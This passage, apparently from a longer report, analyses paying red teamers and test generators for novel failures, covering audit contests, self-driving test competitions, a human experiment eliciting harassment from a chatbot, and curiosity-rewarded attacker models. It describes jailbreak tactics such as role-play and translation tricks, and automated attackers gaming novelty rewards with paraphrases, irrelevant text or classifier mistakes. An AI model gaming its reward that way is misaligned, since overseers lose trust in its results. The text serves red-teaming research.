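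The faster payouts shrink with each duplicate, the more an auditor can gain by disputing how reports are grouped. With five claimants, an auditor who gets a report moved into its own group goes from 1.04 shares to 10 under Code4rena's formula, and from 0.63 to 10 under halving.

Code4rena allowed 48 hours after the preliminary judgment for auditors and the sponsor to point out duplicates the judge had missed or grouped wrongly. Until January 2026, only auditors with a senior role could take part. After that, anyone who had verified their identity and submitted at least one finding could comment, but most could comment only on their own submissions, and nobody could add new evidence. C couldn't argue that A's and B's reports belonged together unless C held the senior role.

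At Cantina, only the person who submitted a finding can appeal, and a failed appeal takes $100 from their future earnings. This discourages hopeless appeals, but a change of grouping can be worth thousands of dollars. Sorting many reports is also slow. Sherlock's *Judging* describes a first phase in which many people helped group reports, with one day allowed for every 100.

### Obstacles to using several accounts

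Drastic Watermelon's analysis is theoretical and reports no case of an auditor using these tactics. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has used them, because a successful cheat would look like several honest auditors who found the same bug.

A cheat would have to hide links between the accounts and vary their submission times and writing styles. Drastic Watermelon thought AI-text detectors would catch anyone who used a language model to rewrite the reports, which may have been optimistic even in 2025. Code4rena's judges rejected reports that looked like direct copies, so the cheat also had to write two good reports that read differently. With one honest rival, a second copy that earned only quarter credit would have lowered the cheat's total from 4.25 shares to 4.01.

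Identity checks were probably a stronger defense. For contests starting on or after March 23, 2026, Code4rena's *Awarding process* required anyone with lifetime earnings of $1,000 or more to verify their identity before receiving further payments. In the $50,000 example, A's second account would earn about $7,000, so A would need an accomplice willing to show identity documents. Smaller payments could still have gone to unverified accounts, although every recipient had to supply tax information.

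## Self-driving car test competitions: scoring how different the failures are

Paying less for each duplicate still requires someone to decide which findings are duplicates. A sponsor can avoid that yes-or-no decision by scoring how different the failures are. Software-testing researchers did this from 2021 to 2024 in a yearly contest for programs that design virtual roads. Each program tried to make a simulated car leave its lane and could test hundreds of roads in a few hours, so the contest closely resembles a parameter sweep.

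### How a road makes a car fail

A program places a series of points on a map 200 meters square, and the software joins them with a smooth curve to make a road. The positions of the points are the parameters. Everything else stays fixed, with flat ground, sunny weather and two lanes. A road is invalid if it crosses itself, leaves the map or turns too sharply. Without the last rule, a program could win with bends that no car could take. Humeniuk and colleagues use a similar rule for traffic, discarding crashes in which the other car cut in too close for the tested car to react.

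In 2023 and 2024, the programs had three hours to test each of two drivers. BeamNG.AI, which comes with the simulator, is given the whole road in advance and drove at up to 70 km/h. Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images, drove at up to 25 km/h. A failure occurred when more than 85% of the car was outside its lane for BeamNG.AI, or more than 10% for Dave-2.

Once a program has found a bend where the driver fails, it can move a point slightly and probably get another failure. *SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues) argues that such repeats waste computing time by exposing the same issues again. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues) says only that similar failures "likely" expose the same issues. The organizers never checked this assumption with the fix test.

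### How the scoring changed

| Year | What the organizers compared | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Shape of the road near the failure | Average distance from each failure to the one least like it |
| 2022 | Two features of the road and the driving | Share of cells filled in a 10 × 10 map |
| 2023 | Four features | Share of cells filled in a 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 map |
| 2024 | The same four features | Map coverage combined with two measures based on clusters |

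In every edition, the organizers looked only at the road from 30 meters before the failure to 30 meters after it, so a program couldn't make an old failure look new by changing a distant part of the road.

The 2021 score treated each 60-meter section as a list of angles between short straight pieces. The distance between two sections was a weighted edit distance, which measures how much one list has to change to become the other. For a set of *N* failures, the score was:

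sparseness = (sum of each failure's distance to the failure furthest from it) / *N*

This formula can reward spam. Suppose three failures lie along a line at positions 0, 5 and 10. Their distances to the farthest other failure are 10, 5 and 10, so the sparseness is the average, 8.33. Adding 97 copies of the failure at 0 raises it to 9.95. Removing the middle failure from the original three raises it to 10, even though the team has then found less. The formula also gives two very different failures the same score as eight, if all of them are equally far apart.

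Panichella and colleagues reported failure counts alongside this score, and the two measures often ranked the programs differently. GABExploit, a program designed to maximize failures, found more than 120 in some runs and none in others, and those it found weren't very diverse. Swat averaged fewer than three failures but had high sparseness. Frenetic did well on both measures.

The 2022 contest replaced sparseness with a map. The organizers divided two features into ten intervals each and counted how many of the resulting 100 cells a program's failures filled, relative to the cells that all the programs filled together. In 2023, the map had four features:

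- **Direction coverage:** how many compass directions the road section takes.
- **Maximum curvature:** how tight its sharpest bend is.
- **Steering variation:** the standard deviation of the car's steering angle.
- **Mean lateral position:** how close the car drives to the edges of its lane.

The first two features describe the road and the last two describe the driving. A second failure in the same cell of the map, even an exact copy, adds nothing to the score. But two nearly identical failures count as different if they fall on opposite sides of a cell boundary. With four features, 16 cells meet at each interior corner, so a program that found a failure near a corner might fill several cells by making tiny changes to it.

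### In 2023, the diversity score tracked the failure count

Six programs entered in 2023. The table gives averages per run:

| Program | BeamNG.AI failures | Map coverage | Dave-2 failures | Map coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.3 | 13.8% | 6.0 | 8.5% |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 9.1% | 4.2 | 5.9% |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 6.4% | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 4.3% | 1.4 | 2.0% |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 0.6% | 2.4 | 3.4% |
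| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.2 | 0.3% |

The published ranking gives the two coverage columns the other way round, almost certainly by mistake, because that would mean WOGAN covered far more of the map with 0.4 failures than with 22.8.

With the columns corrected, coverage is almost proportional to the number of failures. Each failure of Dave-2 added about 1.4 percentage points for every program, and each failure of BeamNG.AI added about 0.3. For each driver, counting failures would have ranked the programs in the same order as coverage did. Biagiola and colleagues took the similar trend in the two measures as a sign that the failures were quite diverse, but moderately similar failures could easily have landed in different cells, because the map had 10,000 cells and no program averaged more than 44 failures per run.

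### In 2024, the program with the most failures came last

*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) describes a score that also uses clusters. The organizers pooled the failures from all the programs and reduced the four features to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar points close together. They then used K-means, which sorts points into K groups, each around a center, and chose the K that gave the most clearly separated groups.

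A program's cluster coverage is the share of the K clusters in which it found at least one failure. Its entropy measures how evenly its failures are spread over them. If a fraction *p_j* of its failures falls in cluster *j*, then:

entropy = −(sum of *p_j* × log₂ *p_j*) / log₂ K

This is 0 if all the failures are in one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly over all K. The final score gives map coverage a weight of one half and the other two measures a quarter each:

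| Driver | Program | Failures | Map coverage | Cluster coverage | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI | AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| BeamNG.AI | CRAG | 41.2 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| BeamNG.AI | OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Dave-2 | CRAG | 16.8 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Dave-2 | AmbieGenVAE | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
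| Dave-2 | OptAngle | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

OptAngle made BeamNG.AI fail about four times as often as CRAG did, but covered less than half as much of the map. The figures imply that OptAngle's 167 failures filled at most about 20 cells of the map. A sponsor paying $100 per failure would have paid OptAngle $16,720 for an average run and CRAG $4,120. The diversity score put CRAG first overall and OptAngle last. The map therefore did detect heavy repetition, though using it had barely affected the ranking a year earlier.

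Each extra failure in a crowded cluster lowers a team's entropy score but leaves its coverage unchanged. Suppose a perfect clustering of the warehouse failures has eight clusters, one for each of the rival's causes, which include the first team's three. The first team's 300 failures give it an entropy of 0.18. If it submits only one failure per cause, its entropy rises to 0.53 and its cluster coverage stays at 3/8. A team paid by entropy would remove its own duplicates, which saves the sponsor work. But it would have to guess which failures the sponsor will group together, and it might throw away a rare one that only looks like a repeat.

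Pooling everyone's failures can also let one program distort the clustering. K-means places cluster centers to keep them close to the points, so thousands of similar failures from one program can attract several centers. K-means may then split those failures into several clusters and merge a rival's rare ones.

Later contests on simulated self-driving cars switched to selecting existing tests in 2025 and to ordering them in 2026. The main metric in 2026 counted every failing test as a fault, according to *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026).

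### Why random parameters look novel

To score novelty, the sponsor can measure the distance between two tests' parameters or between the system's behavior in them. Parameter distance is easier to calculate because the sponsor doesn't have to run the tests, but it becomes unreliable when a test has many parameters and only a few of them matter.

Suppose a red team draws *n* settings at random from a *d*-dimensional cube. Each setting has about 1/*n* of the volume to itself, and a small cube of that volume has sides of length *n*^(−1/*d*). The typical distance from one setting to its nearest neighbor shrinks at the same rate, apart from effects at the edges:

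| Parameters varied | Nearest-neighbor distance after 300 draws, relative to starting scale | Increase in draws needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2 times |
| 2 | 6% | 4 times |
| 4 | 24% | 16 times |
| 10 | 57% | 1,024 times |

With two parameters, the 300th draw is close to an earlier one and gets a low novelty score. With ten parameters, the distance to the nearest earlier draw has fallen by less than half after 300 draws, and reducing it to 6% of its starting value would take about 2.4 trillion draws.

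If the first warehouse team kept the sun low and varied the other nine parameters at random, the nearest-neighbor distance after 300 draws would still be 53% of its starting scale. The spam would look novel because floor wetness, object height and other parameters that don't affect the glare keep changing. A failure with a new cause could even score lower than the spam. For example, if the team changed only the object height in an earlier setting, the robot might fail for a different reason at a point very close to the old one.

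A score can also miss repeats because of how it combines distances. Blattner, Birchler and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, trained a road generator on earlier tests and got about 509 failures in two hours of simulation. They treated two roads as duplicates if they were less than 0.2 apart. Generated roads were on average 0.15 from the nearest training road, and about 300 of the 1,174 were more than 0.2 from every training road. But the median distance to the training roads averaged 0.6, which the researchers describe as relatively high diversity. A copy of one road can be far from most of the others, so a sponsor looking for repeats should use the distance to the nearest road.

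Parameter distance works better when most of the parameters affect behavior. Klikovits, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, planned a test of this for road shapes. They wanted a measure that stays the same when the whole road is rotated slightly, which shouldn't affect how a car drives, but changes when a straight road is given a gentle bend, which should. They also wanted one that never falls when a road is added to a set and doesn't change when the added road is a copy. The 2021 sparseness score fails the last two requirements.

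Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2026) published the results under the same title. They compared 53 measures of road diversity with the diversity of the resulting driving, using more than 97,000 roads and two drivers. The best measure, a feature map, had a correlation of 0.95 with behavioral diversity. Varied roads therefore produce varied driving, at least when the tests differ mainly in road shape. A warehouse sweep with nine irrelevant parameters is a much harder case. The researchers also didn't test whether varied driving reveals more defects.

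### Two defects, one swerve

Behavioral distance removes much of the spam, because the warehouse robot's glare failures look alike regardless of the floor or objects. Novelty scores for chatbots involve the same choice, since they can compare either the wording of attacks or the answers the attacks produce.

Different defects can cause the same behavior. Suppose one car runs wide on a tight bend because its neural network underestimates the curve. A second car has a good network, but its software limits how far the wheels can turn, so it runs wide too. The first car needs its network retrained, and the second needs its limit changed, but both failures may land in the same cell of the contest's map. A program that had already found the first failure would then earn nothing for the second, which is a merging error. The steering limit could also cause failures on bends of different shapes, and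 the map would then split one defect across several cells.

Much recent work still defines diversity by behavior. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compares programs that look for crashes in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. AV-Fuzzer, an older program, averaged 302 collisions of 5 types, while the paper's new method averaged 310 of 11 types. Counting types is useful here because the collision totals are almost the same, but the types describe the vehicles' paths and maneuvers, not defects. *SimFusion* (2026), another driving-test method, reports failure diversity as coverage and entropy.

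*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking causes. It takes 30 failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and uses language models to propose variants with different weather, routes or road users but the same root cause. "Root cause" here means the chain of events that led to the failure, not the faulty code. For example, another vehicle blocks the route and the car doesn't slow down.

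Of 180 variants, 94 led to a failure, and 84 of those looked compatible with the original failure. Reviewers compared videos and driving records with a description of the original cause, and judged that 65 variants clearly had the same cause and 34 were borderline. So at least 19 of the 84 compatible-looking failures lacked clear evidence of a shared cause. These labels are uncertain because the reviewers didn't repair Autoware and some records were incomplete.

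The 65 confirmed variants differ on the surface but share a cause, so they are the sort of spam that a novelty score should catch. A sponsor could test a proposed score on a set like this before using it to set payments. If the variants scored about as high as failures with different causes, using the score would mean paying for superficial changes, such as different weather. A red team could use the same method to produce such variants deliberately, although only 36% of attempts clearly succeeded here.

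### Measuring only the parameters that matter

Some researchers try to connect parameters and behavior. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes a fuzzer that treats a test as valuable if it reveals a new causal link between the scenario, the car's actions and a violation. The fuzzer also focuses its changes on the parts of the scenario that most affect the result. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes ROCAS, a tool that narrows down the causes of a failure by rerunning it with changes to the software and the physical settings.

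The warehouse sponsor could use reruns to decide which parameters to include in the distance. It would replay each of the 300 failures ten times, each time resetting one parameter to an ordinary value. If raising the sun to an ordinary angle is the only change that prevents a failure, that failure's signature is "sun angle", and differences in the other nine parameters no longer make it look new. The 3,000 runs would take less than an hour and a half at the speed of Kim's robot-arm simulations.

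Two different defects, such as a camera overexposing and sunlight interfering with a distance sensor, would still share a signature if both depend on low sun. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* cites a study of 221 robot-software bugs in which failures often involved several components even though the repair was in a single file. To separate defects like these two, the sponsor would have to change parts of the software as well as the scene.

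A red team could also combine two known triggers, such as low sun and a low object, just as a fuzzer's operator could combine two known bugs. The sponsor should therefore reset all the known triggers together before paying for a new cause.

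## An experiment that paid human red teamers for novelty

People may respond less predictably to pay for novelty than a program that designs virtual roads responds to its score. In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (2024), Rehse, Valet and Walter proposed paying red teamers more for failures that are more harmful and more novel. They hoped this would keep a large group of testers from all trying the same few attacks.

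The three economists then tested the idea in two experiments, one in April 2025 with 521 participants and one in July 2025 with 554. They preregistered both, publishing their predictions and planned analyses in advance. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) describes the results, but it is a working draft that still contains notes about missing tables. A later version by the same three researchers is a chapter of Johannes Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026). The chapter gives fuller results and revises some of the draft's conclusions.

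### How participants earned a bonus

The participants were US residents from Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Their task was to make a chatbot produce harassment. The chatbot ran on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model with weak safeguards. A model that almost always refused would have given the researchers few differences to measure.

Each person held three chats and could write anything. OpenAI's moderation software gave every reply a harassment score from 0 to 1, called "harm" below. The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. The control group saw the harm score and earned a bonus proportional to the highest harm score in each chat. The novelty group also saw a novelty score, and its bonus depended on harm multiplied by novelty.

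Only the best reply in each chat counted, so nobody could collect more than three bonuses. The experiments tested whether paying for novelty makes many people, each with a few attempts, spread out over different failures, so they provide little evidence about a team that submits hundreds of variations on one failure.

### Measuring novelty with embeddings

Novelty scores for driving tests compare parameters or behavior. For a chatbot, the researchers compared the meaning of its replies, using embeddings as ProbeAgent does for written explanations. Each embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, works like an arrow, and texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The novelty of a reply is then:

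novelty = the smallest value of (1 − cosine similarity) between the reply and any earlier reply

Suppose each list had only two numbers. An earlier reply about politics is at (1, 0) and one about sport is at (0.6, 0.8). A new reply at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.96 to the second, so the distances are 0.2 and 0.04. Its novelty is 0.04, the distance to the nearest earlier reply. In the experiments, the researchers also rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

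The comparison covered every earlier reply in the same group, no matter who had obtained it, except those in the current chat. This exception let people refine an attack over several messages without lowering their score.

### Why there were two pay scales

Multiplying by a novelty score between 0 and 1 lowers the bonus. If the researchers had tested only that rule, any worse performance by the novelty group might have been due to low pay rather than the second objective. They therefore repeated the experiment with a novelty score from 1 to 2 and kept the control group's rule the same.

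Here are the payouts for four replies if the full bonus is £1 per chat and the second scale simply adds 1 to the first:

| Reply | Harm | Novelty (0–1) | Control | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and fairly new | 0.6 | 0.4 | £0.60 | £0.24 | £0.84 |
| Exact repeat of an earlier reply | 0.6 | 0 | £0.60 | £0 | £0.60 |
| Mild but very new | 0.1 | 0.9 | £0.10 | £0.09 | £0.19 |
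| Severe but nearly a repeat | 0.9 | 0.1 | £0.90 | £0.09 | £0.99 |

In the first experiment, the novelty group could never earn more than the control group for the same reply, so higher pay could not have been the reason if novelty pay had helped. In the second, the novelty group could never earn less for the same reply, so if novelty pay hurt, lower pay could not have been the reason.

Comparing the two scales doesn't fully separate the effect of pay from the effect of the objective, because the second scale also weakens the reward for novelty. Raising novelty from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the bonus by 67% on the first scale, but only by 15% on the second (from 1.3 to 1.5). An exact repeat earns nothing on the first scale but the full control price on the second, so a sponsor who wanted to stop paying for duplicates could not use the second.

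### Harm fell and novelty barely rose

For each chat, the researchers picked the reply with the highest product of harm and novelty, then averaged over each person's three chats. With novelty on the 0–1 scale throughout, the group averages were:

| | First experiment, control | First experiment, novelty pay | Second experiment, control | Second experiment, novelty pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
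| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harm × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Paying red teamers for novelty lowered the quantity that the pay rewarded, by 22% in the first experiment and 18% in the second. Harm fell by more than a fifth in both, and the differences in novelty were tiny and could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had predicted the opposite. One-sided tests for a fall give p = 0.025 and p = 0.037, but a two-sided test is fairer when a result contradicts the prediction, and it gives 0.050 and 0.074. Walter calls both of these significant, though the second misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Combining the two experiments with a standard method (Stouffer's) gives stronger evidence, with a two-sided p of about 0.008. The evidence for a fall in harm is stronger in each experiment, with two-sided values of 0.005 and 0.016.

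Lower effort may explain part of the first result. The novelty group sent 8.5 messages per chat, compared with 9.3 in the control group. In the second experiment, where the novelty group could expect to earn more, the two groups sent almost the same number, but harm still fell.

Walter attributes this to people struggling to pursue two goals at once, but the evidence is indirect. A language model labelled the strategies in each chat, and most strategies produced less harm in the novelty group. In the first experiment, for example, the average harm from hypothetical questions was 0.24 in the novelty group and 0.34 in the control group. But the labels are broad, so the novelty group's hypothetical questions may have been tamer. That group also used hate speech less often (37% of chats against 46% in the first experiment) and wrote slightly more positive messages. Some people may have looked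 for novelty in topics that were unlikely to make the chatbot abusive.

Rewards for originality have worked in an easier task. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomized trials in which people wrote with AI help. Writers rewarded for being original relative to their peers produced a more varied collection of texts than writers rewarded for quality alone. Perhaps the rewards worked because most people can write an acceptable text and have attention left to make it unusual. Many of the red teamers, by contrast, couldn't get a harmful reply at all.

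Skill mattered a great deal. When Walter split participants by how much they earned, the top half accounted for nearly all the novelty-weighted harm in both groups. Some gap was inevitable because earnings partly measure the same success, but this one was very large. Novelty pay didn't help the better performers either. Professional red teamers might handle two goals better than Prolific workers did in sessions of about 35 minutes. But professionals usually attack models with much stronger safeguards, where getting any harmful reply takes more of their attention.

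### Why novelty pay looked cheaper

The 2025 draft reports that novelty pay was more efficient in the first experiment, meaning that each unit of bonus money bought more novelty-weighted harm. In the second experiment, it bought less. Walter's dissertation calls the first result an artifact of the payment rule, and arithmetic shows why.

In the first experiment, the novelty group earned a bonus at a fixed rate per unit of novelty-weighted harm. At a rate of £1, each pound bought one unit, whatever people did. The control group earned £1 per unit of harm, and the novelty of that harm was about 0.4, so each pound bought about 0.4 units of novelty-weighted harm. The novelty group would therefore have produced more novelty-weighted harm per pound even if both groups had written identical messages.

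On the second scale, a reply with novelty 0.4 costs 1.4 times its harm, so a pound buys 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29 units. A pound paid to the control group still buys 0.4 units. To match that, the novelty group would have needed an average novelty of about 0.67, far above anything either group achieved.

A sponsor comparing payout rules should therefore measure value separately from the payout formula. Otherwise, the rule that pays least for a given reply will look best, even if it makes the red team less effective. It would be fairer to give two groups the same total budget and count the distinct harmful failures each one finds.

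### Setting a minimum level of harm

The novelty group produced more replies with almost no harm. A sponsor has no use for these, however unusual they are, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only replies above a minimum harm score. The average novelty of the remaining replies was:

| Minimum harm | First experiment, control | First experiment, novelty pay | Second experiment, control | Second experiment, novelty pay |
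|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.398 | 0.376 | 0.391 |
| 0.25 | 0.390 | 0.415 | 0.391 | 0.400 |
| 0.50 | 0.406 | 0.425 | 0.403 | 0.419 |
| 0.75 | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.417 | 0.439 |

Novelty is higher under novelty pay in every row, and only the 0.75 result in the first experiment could easily be due to chance. The results for harm multiplied by novelty are less consistent. Novelty pay did significantly better at the three lower minimums in the first experiment, but only at the highest minimum in the second.

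These averages leave out how many replies passed the filter. If novelty pay produced fewer but slightly more varied harmful replies, the sponsor could still end up with fewer distinct failures. Comparing only the replies that passed can also mislead, because the payment rule affected which ones did. For example, a tester who succeeds less often may have only unusual successes to compare.

Walter still recommends a minimum, or quality floor, for good reason. On the first scale in the payout table, a mild reply with high novelty earns £0.09, the same as a severe reply that is nearly a repeat. With a floor of 0.5, the mild reply would earn nothing. The sponsor could then pay for replies above the floor based on novelty alone. Testers would have one goal at a time, first getting a harmful reply and then finding a different one.

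Nobody in these experiments worked under such a rule, so its effect on behavior is unknown. Weaker testers might give up, because the average harm scores imply that more than half of the selected replies in every group would have scored below a floor of 0.5. Testers might also learn to produce replies that the moderation software scores just above the floor, so a person should check a sample of replies near it.

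The floor should apply to the novelty comparison as well. The experiments compared each new reply with all earlier replies, including harmless ones. If one tester has a friendly chat about a football club and another later gets the chatbot to harass the club's fans, the shared topic could lower the second reply's novelty even though nobody had found that failure before. A rival could exploit this by filling the record with harmless replies on promising topics. Comparing new replies only with earlier ones that passed the floor would make this much harder.

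### Earlier replies score higher

The nearest-neighbor score depends on when a reply arrives. Each group in the first experiment sent nearly 7,000 messages, so a reply near the end had thousands of possible near-matches, while an early reply had only a few. Novelty scores fell over time, as the researchers had predicted.

This complicates their own analysis, so they checked in two ways whether order explained the result. First, they looked only at the last 15% of replies, when one more entry hardly changes the collection. In the first experiment, novelty-weighted harm in these replies averaged 0.041 under novelty pay and 0.112 in the control group. In the second, the averages were 0.084 and 0.106, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also replaced novelty with each reply's distance from the average of its group's finished collection, which doesn't depend on order. Harm multiplied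 by this distance was again lower under novelty pay, significantly so in both experiments. Order therefore probably doesn't explain the main result, though the evidence from late replies is weak in the second experiment.

When a sponsor pays for novelty, the order in which testers report failures affects who gets paid. If two testers independently find the same failure, the second may earn almost nothing, much as in a bug bounty that pays only the first reporter. A tester's income also depends on how many people searched before them.

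Recalculating all the scores after the deadline would remove the advantage of going first, but the original finder could then lose the whole bonus. If each reply's score is its distance to the nearest other reply, two identical replies both score zero, whether the second person found the same thing independently or copied it. The sponsor could instead group similar replies at the deadline and divide one payment among the people who found them. This would require a sharing formula like the ones audit contests use, and defenses against people who submit under several names.

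### Shared guesses about what is new

In both experiments, the novelty group's messages were slightly more varied than the control group's, as measured by their distance from their group's average. The differences were statistically significant but tiny, at 0.3% in the first experiment and less than 0.2% in the second. The chatbot's replies were not consistently more varied. Different questions can draw similar answers, so a sponsor who rewards unusual prompts may pay for more varied prompts without getting more varied failures.

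The average position of the novelty group's messages also differed from the control group's. Rehse and colleagues suggest in their draft that participants may have shared beliefs about what counts as novel. If everyone avoids politics as too obvious and many then choose sport, the group's average shifts without its messages spreading out much. Walter is more cautious, because the shift was only about 5% of the typical distance between a message and its group's average, and small differences in writing style might account for some of it.

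Still, the novelty score does little to help testers avoid duplicating one another's work. They learn that a reply is close to an earlier one only after they have obtained it, and the score doesn't show which areas remain unexplored. Walter suggests showing testers a map of earlier findings or naming neglected areas. Assigning each tester a different topic would be simpler, but the experiments didn't test this.

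Guidance also affects what testers find. Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions for an AI attacker over 22,500 simulated attacks and kept the attack method the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the target risk both worked better than descriptions in between. People may respond differently from an AI attacker, but a sponsor should at least test its guidance on a small group first.

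### New topics, same weakness

Embeddings mostly capture what a reply is about, which may have little to do with why the safeguards failed. In the first experiment, the most common strategies were hate speech, insults and promoting violence, which averaged between 0.19 and 0.35 for harm. Asking the chatbot to play a character and asking for more or nastier examples were less common but worked much better, each averaging more than 0.5 in the control group. But average novelty stayed between about 0.33 and 0.43 for every strategy, so a tester who discovered a better way past the safeguards would have earned more for harm but hardly any more for novelty.

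Suppose a chatbot drops its safeguards whenever it plays a rude comedian. A tester asks the comedian to mock politicians, then neighbors, then football fans. The three replies cover different topics, so each could earn a good novelty score. But training the chatbot to keep its safeguards while playing a character might stop all three. If so, they are duplicates under the fix test, and paying for each is a splitting error.

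The sponsor could also pay too little for a new kind of attack. Another tester might get nearly the same joke about politicians by asking the chatbot to translate it from French. This reply would earn almost nothing because it resembles the comedian's, even though retraining the model on role play might not stop the translation trick. The sponsor could compare the attacks as well as the replies, but the comedian prompts would still differ in topic, so they could still count as novel. The sponsor would do better to retrain the model or block the first trick, then replay both attacks to see which still work.

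Rehse and colleagues made no such repairs, and they studied only one model and one kind of harm. The extra novelty they found among harmful replies could have come from new weaknesses, or from the same few weaknesses exploited on more topics.

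## Red-team models trained with a novelty reward

A sponsor can also reward novelty when training an automated red team. This red team is a language model (the attacker) that learns to write messages that make another model (the target) misbehave. The reward is a numerical score, and it shapes the attacker more directly than a bonus shapes a person because training keeps pushing the attacker towards the messages that score highest.

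### Why a reward for success produces repeats

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker by trial and error. The attacker writes a batch of messages, the target answers them, and a classifier scores each answer for harm. An algorithm then adjusts the attacker to make it more likely to write the messages that drew high-scoring answers. A training run repeats this hundreds of times.

Suppose the attacker has found two attacks. Attack A works 90% of the time and attack B 80%. If the attacker uses each half the time, its average reward is 0.85. If it uses only A, the average is 0.9, so training teaches it to stop using B, even though B may expose a different defect. Small changes to A don't lower the reward, so the attacker ends up writing near-copies of it.

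### Adding novelty to the reward

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added terms that make repeats less valuable. In simplified form, their reward for each message is:

reward = harm − β × drift + 0.01 × unpredictability + word novelty + meaning novelty − gibberish

- Drift measures how far the attacker's writing has moved from that of the ordinary language model it started as. The penalty, with a small weight β, keeps the text readable.
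- Unpredictability is higher for messages that the attacker was unlikely to write, which discourages it from settling on one.
- Word novelty falls when a message shares short sequences of words with earlier messages.
- Meaning novelty is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the message's embedding and those of all earlier messages.
- Gibberish is a detector's estimate of the chance that the message is nonsense. Hong and colleagues used this penalty only in tests where the target had to follow instructions.

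They compared this attacker with one trained on success alone, one with an added reward for varied replies from the target, and two untrained attackers given only instructions or examples. Each method wrote 100,000 messages in a text-completion test and 40,000 in the instruction tests. In the completion test, the novelty-trained attacker wrote more varied messages than the other trained attackers and drew about as many toxic replies. In the instruction tests, it drew more toxic replies than they did. Simpler ways to increase variety worked less well. A larger drift penalty made messages more varied but less effective, and more random sampling still produced less variety than the novelty terms did.

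The attacker also found 196 messages that drew "toxic" replies from a version of Llama 2 whose developers had measured a toxicity rate of 0%. But some of the published examples look more like confused refusals than harmful replies. In one, the target's reply was that college football is not a real or safe sport, and the classifier gave it a 51% chance of being toxic. The attacker may partly have learned to find mistakes in the classifier.

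The sum in the meaning term has a weakness too. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the attacker has written 99 messages at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). A close paraphrase of the lone message has a total similarity of about 1 to the earlier messages. A message with a new meaning, at (0.6, 0.8), has a total of 60.2, so the term scores the paraphrase as far more novel. The paraphrase keeps that advantage until there are about 300 versions of the lone message. The word term would detect an exact copy, but not a paraphrase. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards for new meaning based on past messages encourage diversity at first but become less effective as training continues.

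### The noisy television

The gibberish penalty guards against an old problem in curiosity research, where novelty often means surprise and random events stay surprising however often the agent sees them. The agent learns to predict what it will see next, and its reward is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what it then saw. A corridor becomes predictable after a few visits, so its reward falls towards zero and the agent moves on. But if a television switches to one of 1,000 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button, even a perfect predictor can give each channel only a probability of 1/1,000, so each press keeps earning log 1,000, or about 6.9.

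In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put such a television in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent never found the goal in the farthest room without a curiosity reward, but usually learned to reach it every time with one. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal.

Random words can act like the television for an attacker that writes text. Novelty based on distance falls as similar messages accumulate, but twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁸⁰ sequences, so a random string will still look new. Random settings of irrelevant parameters look new in a simulator for much the same reason.

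A gibberish detector blocks the crudest version of this trick, but the attacker can add fluent, irrelevant text instead. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this behavior in RL-Hammer, an earlier automated attacker. When its developers rewarded varied text, RL-Hammer changed the capitalization and wording of the same attack or put irrelevant text in front of it.

The randomness can also come from the target. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different replies. Hong and colleagues' comparison attacker, which was rewarded for varied replies, exploited this. In their published examples, it sends an identical question three times and gets three different replies.

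*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the noisy-TV problem and its first remedy to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The remedy is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, so static gives no reward because it never becomes more predictable. A later remedy ignores whatever the agent cannot affect, but this fails if the agent can change the channel with a remote control. An attacker that chooses its own words has similar control over what it sees. For a red team, the equivalent of the first remedy would be to reward findings that help the sponsor predict or prevent other failures.

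### Separating the topic from the attack

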